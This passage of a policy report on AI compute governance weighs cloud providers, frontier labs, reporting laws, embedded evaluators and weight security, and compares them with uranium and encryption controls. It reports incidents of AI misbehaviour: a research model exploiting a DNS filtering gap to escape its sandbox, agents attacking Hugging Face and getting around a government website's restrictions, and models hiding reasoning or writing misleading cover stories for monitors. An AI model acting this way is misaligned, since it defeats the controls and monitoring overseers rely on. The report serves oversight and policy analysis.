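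None of the governments has openly defied the rule. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data center operators should comply (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Singapore said it was studying the details (Garekar, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, 2026). Its government also defended the country's reputation as a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws (quoted in Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026).

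Malaysia may do more to make the rule work than BIS can from Washington, because Malaysian officials can enter a building in Johor and demand its customer list. American officials generally need their help to do that. A few days before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said the government was considering a law to monitor data centers, including their use of high-performance chips (AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)).

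John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule, saying it closed a loophole that China had exploited for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Colette Kress, then NVIDIA's interim chief executive, said the company was still studying the controls but expected strong results anyway, because demand for its chips far exceeded supply. If she is right, NVIDIA will lose little from the rule, and most of the cost will fall on data centers that borrowed money to serve Chinese customers.

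### Privacy

Cloud providers hold the records of hospitals, newspapers and political parties as well as AI labs. A duty to monitor the largest AI developers could be extended to any of these customers, and a government could use the same records to find its critics. The billing ceiling is the best protection, because a provider doesn't need to examine customers who have bought too little compute to reach the threshold. Lowering the threshold would improve detectability but weaken this protection.

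Even basic records can reveal trade secrets. A rival could work out when a lab started and finished a large training run from the number of chips the lab rented and the pattern of their power draw. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all rent computing power to AI developers while building models of their own, so the company doing the checking may also be a competitor. Providers already have much of this information, but a legal duty to collect, analyze and keep it would give more of their employees a reason to look at it.

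Foreign customers also worry that an American provider might report them to the American government. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that oversight could make it harder for American companies to sell cloud services abroad, especially to other governments. They also think the scheme will succeed only if many countries adopt it, since customers could otherwise move to providers in countries with weaker rules. An American regulator would lose sight of customers who left American providers to protect their privacy, so weak privacy protection would eventually weaken detection too.

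### How cloud providers rate

Cloud providers rate medium for detectability. A provider will almost certainly notice when a customer is using thousands of chips, and it can probably recognize a conventional training run without reading any data. It finds it much harder to identify who is behind a well-constructed front company. A government learns only what the provider records and passes on, so detectability would be low if the provider wanted to protect its customer.

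Excludability is high for a large customer of a provider that the regulator can reach. The provider can stop the service at once and restore it if the cutoff was a mistake, and few other providers have enough spare chips to take over a frontier training run. Excludability is low for customers who need only a few hundred chips and for Chinese companies using Chinese clouds. The United States has real but indirect power over foreign providers that depend on American chips. How effective that power is should become clearer after the February deadline.

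Quantifiability is high for one customer at one provider, because the bill gives a firm upper limit on the computation used and an auditor can check it. It is medium for a customer's total use, because nobody adds up the bills from unrelated providers. A developer trying to stay below a threshold therefore has an incentive to use several.

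## Frontier labs

Frontier labs are easy to identify because they need customers, investors and enormous numbers of chips. An official in Washington or Brussels could probably list most of them from memory. It is much harder to find out what they are training and which models they already use internally, because a cloud provider can count the hours of computing a lab rents, but only the lab knows what it built with them.

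### Known companies, unknown models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. The article draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely, and some want to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A regulator who tested only public products would therefore be studying models well behind the frontier.

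Outsiders learn about some unreleased models when companies show off their results. An Anthropic mathematician, for example, used a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Outsiders have learned about other models because they caused trouble. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes several such incidents, including a July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In June an agent got around restrictions on an Australian government website for health statistics, but the Australian authorities did not hear about it until September. That incident involved computers outside the lab. If a model stays on the lab's own network, outsiders may have nothing to notice.

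Training compute is no easier to learn about. Erben and colleagues found only 23 models with enough published information to estimate their training compute in two ways. Meta gave detailed figures for Llama 3.1, but the figure usually cited for OpenAI's GPT-4 is an outside estimate. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish.

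### What the law requires labs to report

The European Union, California and New York all use training compute to decide which developers have to report.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also assess and reduce the model's risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. OpenAI has written a separate compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for models the Act covers.

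California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and uses a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, including those for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, applies from January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to resemble California's law, but it has a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents.

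| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the main duties | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue |
| Who calculates the compute | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who receives incident reports | The Commission's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days | A new state office, within 72 hours |
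| Who can check or enforce | The AI Office can demand documents and test the model | The attorney general can seek penalties, but the law requires no outside audit | The new office oversees developers, and the attorney general can seek penalties |

Officials can check the compute a developer reports against its chips and cloud bills, but they have to suspect a problem first. Revenue is easier to check, because accountants already audit it. But a new lab with billions from investors and no product would escape most of the duties in California and New York, no matter how large its training runs.

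The laws also treat internal models differently. The EU's duties mostly concern models placed on the European market, so a model that a company never offers to anyone may not be covered. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. If labs start keeping their best models to themselves, these summaries could become the most important part of the law. But the state will know only what the lab chooses to write, unless an employee contradicts it. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, and their reports may be a better source of information than the summaries. Mills, for example, learned about the unreleased models from people who knew about the internal debates.

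Reporting duties also depend on what counts as an incident. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls counts if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model that breaks out of its test environment without hurting anyone might therefore go unreported.

Illinois has gone further on independent checking. According to CPO Magazine, a bill the state recently passed requires developers to undergo an annual outside audit of their security safeguards and to report critical safety failures within 72 hours.

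### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside researchers used to mainly test the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, an organization that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. Tests of a finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on how the company operates, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and an outsider can't examine that by sending the model questions.

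In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the nonprofit evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR could also read the models' raw "chains of thought", the working they write out before answering.

In October, Anthropic went further and began giving a METR team "employee-like" access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

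This restriction mattered a lot. Between August and October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. About two and a half full-time-equivalent staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR published its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

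The chair of a committee of the British House of Commons wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. On December 4, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report, because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Members of Parliament therefore have to trust METR, which is better than trusting Anthropic alone. METR used Anthropic's models for free but was not paid for the work.

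METR has also criticized the company in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, and METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. In November it published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the company's models as of July. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

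OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16. The terms in the table come from the assessors' announcements and from OpenAI's descriptions, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; restrictions on using what employees say |
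| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception and manipulation | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages. This is a serious limitation, because assessors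 who can't see what worries the staff have to guess what to ask. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The limits on publication matter at least as much. Transluce will study at least one internal-only model but may publish results only about released ones. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will have a chance to act on it. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo can say so, and readers will know where information is missing. They often couldn't know this when companies published their own test results.

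All of these arrangements depend on the lab's consent. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but each lab negotiates the details. OpenAI approves individual Transluce staff and decides on any request for more access. An assessor working on these terms can find mistakes the lab doesn't know about, but is much less likely to find a project the lab has decided to hide.

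### Stopping a training run

An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 gives some idea of how quickly a lab can stop its own work. A research model was running in an environment meant to restrict its internet access. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used it to query an outside chatbot about a research question. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and nobody halted the run by hand until about two and a half hours later.

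OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. TechSpot reports that the pause also covered running those models with tools, and that OpenAI planned to abandon the model involved and start a new run. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the safeguards the company now uses, which 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) summarizes. Training takes place without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. If someone orders a research job to halt, the model's output stops within 35 seconds.

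Thirty-five seconds is a large improvement on two and a half hours, but it counts only the time after someone gives the order. In September, up to 18 minutes passed before anybody acknowledged the alert. The automatic stop is supposed to remove that delay, but an automatic stop failed in September. The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI, so outsiders have to rely on the company's own account of how well the new system works.

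A government could order a lab in its own country to stop. The lab has offices, bank accounts and executives, so it would find it much harder to disappear than a chip smuggler's front company. However, the laws in force were written mainly to obtain information. SB 53 gives California no general power to halt a training run. The European Commission can make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the European market, but that doesn't stop training in San Francisco. Officials could also try to cut off the lab's chips or cloud service, but this would disrupt service for ordinary customers as well as the dangerous project.

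Confirming that a lab had obeyed would be harder than giving the order. When training stops, the lab can use the same chips to answer customers' questions, so the data center's power use might hardly fall. A cloud provider might notice that the regular pattern of training had stopped, but it wouldn't know whether the run involved a model covered by the order. An inspector would need the lab's own records of its jobs and some way to check that they were complete. The access METR will have at OpenAI comes close to this for one run, since it includes intermediate versions of the model and the monitoring records. But OpenAI selected the type of run, and METR can't use this access to search for other runs.

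Antitrust law is a different obstacle for labs that want to slow down together. Altman has backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development so that safeguards can catch up. According to TechSpot, this has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Competitors that agree to do less can look like a cartel. A government order would give them a better legal defense and also bind a lab that preferred to keep going.

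### Keeping a model from spreading

A lab that keeps a model's weights to itself can offer the model over a network, refuse some customers and close the accounts of others. Mills describes one idea in which companies would keep their best models in-house and sell products based on them in fields such as science and mathematics. Customers would get some of the benefits without unrestricted use of the model. But this would do nothing about dangers inside the lab, as Anthropic acknowledged when it told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The model that evaded OpenAI's filters in September was also internal.

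A thief could copy a model's weights quickly. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it would take about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the lab limited outgoing traffic to 100 megabits per second, copying would take about 44 hours, which would give security staff a reasonable chance of noticing. Because copying leaves the original in place, the lab could not discover the theft by taking inventory, as it could with stolen chips.

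If a lab publishes a model's weights, nobody can take them back. The EU's power to order a recall would therefore be of little use for a model like DeepSeek's V3, which anyone could download, though it would be useful for a model that customers reach through the developer's servers.

The United States briefly had an export control on closed model weights. The Biden administration created it in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, under the classification number 4E091. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a company would have needed a license to send such a model's weights to most countries. Published weights were exempt because there was nothing left to protect. Closed models less powerful than the best published one were also exempt, since a foreign buyer could download the better model.

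Companies were supposed to start complying with most of the Diffusion Rule on May 15, 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule of November 2026 formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, as Morrison Foerster explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted that the Diffusion Rule had never been enforced, so there is no record of how well the control on weights would have worked.

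The control on weights would probably have had some effect on a law-abiding lab that wanted to run its best model in a foreign data center, because the lab would have had to apply for a license. A thief would have ignored that requirement. Customs officers can open a crate of servers, but they would have great difficulty finding 2 terabytes of weights in the encrypted traffic leaving a large company. It makes sense that the same November rule dropped the control on weights while tightening the controls on chips.

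### Measuring what a lab does

Regulators could measure a lab's activity by its training compute, its models' results on capability tests (standard tasks that show what a model can do), or its spending.

| Measure | Who has the figures | What it shows well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The lab, and partly its cloud provider | The size of a training run | Says little about how good the methods were |
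| Capability tests | The lab and any evaluators it admits | What a model can do | Results depend on the choice of tests |
| Spending | The lab, its auditors and its suppliers | The size of the whole company | Mixes training with everything else |

Training compute has the clearest unit, but a lab can make better models without using more of it. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up by helping with the research. If that is right, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2027 could be much more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2025, and a fixed compute threshold would treat them alike.

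Capability tests deal with this problem directly, but their results are much less precise and more open to dispute than the number of operations an H100 can perform. METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. It estimated that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers.

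A test can also give the wrong answer because the model notices it is being tested and behaves differently. According to people who spoke to Mills, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the humans monitoring them. A lab near a legal limit might also want a low score. It could choose easier tests, or give the model too little time or too few tools to do well. Compute is therefore a safer basis for a legal threshold than a test score, even though the test is closer to what the law is meant to address. OpenAI uses both approaches. Its framework for complying with the EU's law depends on compute thresholds, but its own Preparedness Framework does not.

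Spending is the easiest of the three to audit, especially for a company that sells shares to the public, as Anthropic now does. It is harder to work out what the money bought. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on H100s at $2.50 per chip-hour. This pays for 4 billion chip-hours, enough for about 5.7 × 10²⁷ operations at 40% utilization. If the lab uses 10% of those hours for training and the rest for serving customers, the training total is 5.7 × 10²⁶. An auditor who knew the exact bill but not this split could be wrong about training by a factor of ten. Spending is more useful as a check on what a lab reports. If a lab reports one modest training run but spends enough for fifty, it should be able to explain how it used the rest of the money.

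These measures would work better together. A regulator could use compute to decide which labs to examine, tests to find out what their models can do, and accounts to look for work the labs had not reported. METR did something like this at Anthropic, with data on test scores, compute and staff numbers. No government has published a comparable study of a lab.

### What only a lab can know

Labs are worth the trouble of regulating because they can find out what a model does. A foundry knows how many wafers it processed and a cloud provider knows how many hours it billed, but neither can tell whether the resulting model can break into computer networks or help design a pathogen. Two training runs that cost the same could produce a model for writing advertisements and a dangerous hacking tool.

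The lab can also see how a problem developed. At OpenAI, for instance, Apollo will investigate whether something in the training rewarded models for undermining their developers. For this it needs training data, intermediate versions of the model and the people who ran the experiments. If it finds such a reward, the lab can change the training. A government that controls only chips can't fix the current model, though it can delay the next one.

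But the lab's knowledge is limited too. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than their developers would be able to trick them, and that many existing safety methods would then stop working. If this happens, even a regulator with full access to the lab will have incomplete information, because the lab's own staff will too.

### How frontier labs rate

Detectability is low for activity inside a lab, although the company itself is easy to find. Outsiders learn about training runs and internal models from the lab, its employees, or damage the models do elsewhere. Evaluators have recently seen much more, but a lab could still keep them away from a project it wanted to hide. The rating would rise to medium if the law gave evaluators a right to enter, choose what to examine, and report to a regulator without the lab's permission.

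Excludability is medium. A government can order a lab in its own jurisdiction to stop, and the lab can refuse customers or halt a run quickly. It is much lower for a foreign lab, which officials may be able to reach only through its chips and cloud services. Excludability is close to zero for a model with public weights, and a stolen model would be nearly as hard to control.

Frontier labs also rate medium on quantifiability. Training compute has an agreed unit, and a cooperative lab can calculate its total well enough for most legal purposes. But outsiders rarely see the records they would need to check that total. Capability tests matter more, and they still have no agreed scale.

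## Do high scores predict control?

Governments tried to control enriched uranium and encryption long before they tried to control AI chips. Officials can weigh, guard and withhold uranium, but anyone can copy an encryption algorithm. The three criteria therefore predict that control should have worked much better for uranium, and on the whole it did. But inspectors missed several nuclear sites, for reasons that matter for chips.

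### Uranium

In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare uranium mining with chip fabrication, and uranium enrichment with training an AI model. Miners extract uranium ore and process it into a powder called yellowcake. An enrichment plant then raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Low-enriched uranium can fuel a power station, and highly enriched uranium can make a bomb. Similarly, a model's abilities may fall below or above some dangerous level.

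The comparison between AI chips and uranium is admittedly inexact. Enrichment changes the uranium, but training turns data into a model and leaves the chips unchanged. A chip is therefore closer to a centrifuge, the spinning machine that enriches uranium, and a data center is closer to an enrichment plant.

Both processes are slow and expensive, and chips even have an advantage because only ASML makes EUV lithography machines. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member countries coordinate their nuclear exports, lists goods with both civilian and nuclear uses, and each of these has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

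The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measures nuclear material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. It is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. The agency schedules its inspections so that nobody can divert that much between two of them. Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the figure therefore affects the agency's budget. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA, which is chronically short of money, did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often.

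At each site, inspectors check the operator's records with a simple sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If the result is larger than measurement error can explain, the operator has to account for the difference.

A government can use these units to estimate how many bombs a stockpile could make. In June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. At 60%, that contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026).

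### What the inspectors missed

Accounting for declared material has worked well. After some 30 years of inspections, the IAEA could say that countries with safeguards agreements had kept this material in peaceful use or had otherwise accounted for it. But countries decide what to declare, and inspectors discovered Iraq's extensive secret weapons program only after the Gulf War in 1991. Newspapers had speculated about such activities for years, but according to an IAEA account of the search, the agency had no hard information, and national governments held the little that existed.

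The inspectors found so much partly because the cease-fire gave them unusual powers. In training material from PNNL, a US national laboratory, one of them calls these "dream conditions for verification". A country that hasn't just lost a war is unlikely to accept them. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives the agency more information and access. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted* points out that countries can choose whether to adopt the protocol.

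Inspectors also had help finding Iran's best-known secret sites. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a nuclear facility at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak, and said that front companies were running them. Commercial satellite photographs confirmed both sites that December, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Milestones*. Another hidden enrichment plant, Fordow, became public in 2009. Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* records the IAEA's concern that Iran might have more. Satellites were useful once somebody knew where to point them, and Epoch AI usually finds data centers the same way.

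Even the count of declared material can fail if inspectors lose access. The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium. Iran has kept inspectors out of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. A year later, the agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. The agency calls this a loss of "continuity of knowledge" (The Korea Times, 2026). According to a statement from the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, no technical obstacle prevents the inspectors from returning.

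Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Quantifiability therefore held for declared nuclear material as long as inspectors could reach it, but detectability failed for undeclared sites. Excludability has held fairly well. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group has used one. Sastry and colleagues give the controls some of the credit, but note that North Korea got around them partly through smuggling networks. The number is also low because many countries that could build a bomb have chosen not to. A registry of AI chips would probably have the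 same weaknesses, because it would be accurate only for honest owners and would go out of date as soon as a government expelled the inspectors.

### Encryption

The attempt to restrict encryption was much less successful. In 1977 three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invented RSA, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. An employee of the National Security Agency warned a professional society of engineers that publishing such research might violate arms export rules. *Scientific American* described RSA that summer anyway, and the researchers later mailed their paper to thousands of readers.

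In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal investigators spent three years on the case and dropped it in 1996 without charging anyone. By then MIT Press had published the code as a book, which readers in other countries could scan to get a working copy of the program.

Excludability was close to zero for encryption software because each copy could be copied again, and blocking one did nothing to the rest. Measuring key length precisely didn't make the software easier to control. During the 1990s, American companies could easily get permission to export software with keys of up to 40 bits. Anyone can count the bits in a key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. The limit was therefore at least as precise as any threshold for AI chips, but a foreign programmer could ignore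 it and write a program with longer keys.

The rules did affect companies that officials could identify and punish. Netscape, for example, offered a weaker version of its browser abroad, which left ordinary foreign users with worse security. The government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000. A control on model weights would likewise bind the labs but not people who had already downloaded a published model.

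Uranium and encryption are only two cases, and other cases might give a less clear result. Still, they suggest that low excludability predicts failure well, and that high scores make control possible but don't guarantee it.

### How chips differ from uranium

Few civilian uses require highly enriched uranium. Iran's power reactor at Bushehr runs on uranium enriched to 4.5%, so a stock enriched to 60% is suspicious in itself. A hospital, a bank and a weapons laboratory could all have good reasons to buy the same H100, so officials have to investigate the buyer. But AI chips are still a tiny part of the chip industry. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 they made up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so a government can control them without restricting phones or laptops.

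A crate of AI servers also emits nothing like uranium's radiation, which detectors at a port can pick up. A data center uses a lot of power, but that doesn't show what its chips were used for. Inspectors can measure how far someone has enriched uranium, whereas a chip that trained a dangerous model last month looks the same as one that translated websites.

Uranium lasts almost indefinitely, while an AI chip becomes outdated within a few years. This helps regulators, because a country that relies on smuggled chips has to keep smuggling them. But it also means the rules go out of date. The IAEA's significant quantities for uranium have stayed the same since 1980 because the physics of a chain reaction doesn't change. The number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls every year, and nobody has established how many would make a model dangerous.

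The most important difference is that anyone who gets a trained model's weights can skip the training, whereas a bomb uses up its uranium, and knowing how to design one is usually not enough to build it. Sastry and colleagues regard this as a significant limit of the comparison and a reason to set up controls before powerful weights become widely available.

### Is compute a good measure of risk?

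The three criteria describe how easily a government can control something, but not whether controlling it would prevent harm. A regulator who chose targets by these scores alone might end up regulating whatever is easiest to count.

Hooker (2024) made an early version of this argument in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calling existing compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and training methods can make up for less compute. None of the policies included a reason for setting the limit at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. The definitions also left loopholes, although the European Commission's guidelines have since closed some of them by specifying which operations count.

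Hooker's examples included Meta's Llama 3 8B, which easily outperformed Falcon 180B, a model with more than 22 times as many parameters. The gap in compute was smaller. Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion, so by the standard formula Falcon took about five times as many operations. Both models used far fewer than 10²⁵ operations, so the comparison is weak evidence about models near the legal limits.

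Another problem with fixed thresholds is that more models cross them each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. Hooker would instead adjust the threshold automatically to cover a set percentage of the models released each year, and would combine compute with other measures in an index of risk. Adjusting the threshold would keep the regulator's workload manageable. But a model that required scrutiny in 2026 might escape it in 2028 with the same capabilities. That would make sense if the main worry is unknown dangers at the frontier, but much less sense if it is a known danger, such as help with designing a pathogen.

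*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that American policy came to rely on compute because agencies already knew how to license and inspect physical goods, and that a debate about which uses of AI are dangerous became one about "what can be counted and controlled". Yet some military uses do not need a frontier model. The Ukrainian military has used models with only millions of parameters, on small computers about 14 times less powerful than an H200. Chinese researchers have assembled a dataset for training a model to recognize radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers.

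Gupta and Reddie would define a weapon by its user's intent or by what the system can do, and test directly for dangerous abilities. If a test showed that a cluster of mid-range chips could find security flaws automatically, the Commerce Department would have to change its limits on hardware. Gupta and Reddie admit that developers could optimize for such tests, and that political choices would influence what gets tested.

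This is a strong argument against treating chip controls as a complete policy on military AI. It is weaker against Sastry and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that specialized military systems would need other approaches. A chip rule strict enough to cover a drone's computer would also cover many harmless devices.

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept that compute is a poor measure of danger. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) treats thresholds as one tool among many and argues that tests of a model's abilities should supplement rather than replace them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends that governments be able to replace the measure as well as raise the number. Researchers haven't reached a consensus. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific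 consensus on AI policy* (2025), regulators can measure training compute reliably but it may be a poor guide to risk, while data on how people use a model may be a better guide but are harder to collect. Regulators can reasonably use compute to choose which models to examine, but they need to carry out those examinations.

Even this modest use is getting harder, because developers need less training compute for a given ability and can get more out of a finished model. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and a developer can also train a small model on the output of a larger one. Sastry and colleagues reply that the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls while that needed to reach the frontier rises, so a threshold can still find the leaders if regulators keep updating it. Computation during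 use is a harder problem. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below the threshold could become as capable as one above it if its user uses enough compute on each answer. The gains eventually level off, but until they do, a regulator would have to consider how each customer runs the model as well as how the developer trained it. *Beyond Training* therefore treats training thresholds as a useful first screen that does little to govern a model afterward.

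### Substitutes and delay

The three criteria describe a stage at one moment, but people who lose access to it will look for a substitute. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that "any single point of control will be circumvented", citing smuggling, more efficient algorithms, and the growing value of small models that don't need the best chips. DeepSeek, for example, released a highly competitive model despite American export controls, and priced it far below its US rivals' models.

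The word "any" is too strong, at least over the periods that matter to governments. The Dutch controls on EUV machines have held since 2019, and China probably won't have its own until after 2030. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls seem to limit how much computing power Chinese companies have. DeepSeek did well with less computing power, but we don't know how well it would have done with more.

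Delay and extra cost can be worthwhile even if a control eventually fails. Sastry and colleagues suggest that compute policy may influence "not whether but *when*" people get certain abilities. A simple model gives an idea of how long the delay might be. If a rival has less compute than the leader, and better methods steadily reduce the compute needed to match the leader's current model, then:

delay in years = log(leader's compute ÷ rival's compute) ÷ log(yearly reduction factor)

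Suppose the compute needed to match a given model falls to a third each year. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would take about 2.1 years to match the leader's current model, and one with a 25th would take about 2.9. If the rival also doubled its compute every year, the delays would shrink to about 1.3 and 1.8 years. These rates are invented, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. The delay would disappear if somebody published or stole the leader's model.

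The value of a two-year delay depends on how people use it. A model that can find flaws in software is less dangerous if defenders have already used a similar one to repair the most important programs. Sastry and colleagues recommend using the computing power that governments can control to prepare defenses against risks from computing power they can't control. If nobody does this, the delay mainly benefits companies that are ahead. The excluded country may also use the time to build its own supply chain, leaving the regulator with less control in ten years than it has now.

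Chatham House proposes that governments layer their controls by limiting large training runs, verifying who uses frontier systems through the cloud, and restricting how people use finished models. An adversary would then have to get around every layer. This is sensible as long as no single trick, such as a front company with convincing papers, can defeat several layers. Chatham House also warns that evasion tends to happen in the gaps between national rules, so countries would need to cooperate.

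### Privacy, power and unequal treatment

Sastry and colleagues warn that compute governance could harm civil liberties, help powerful companies and entrench authoritarian regimes. After an election, a very different government could also inherit powers meant for AI safety. Giving several parties a veto over large training runs might spread power, but it would also let each of them block useful research.

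They propose five safeguards.

| Safeguard | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out small-scale and non-AI computing | Check only customers who rent enough compute for 10²⁶ operations, which cost at least $100 million in early 2024 | Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed limit reaches smaller customers over time |
| Use technology that protects privacy | Tell the regulator only whether a computation followed the rules | Much of the technology still needs research |
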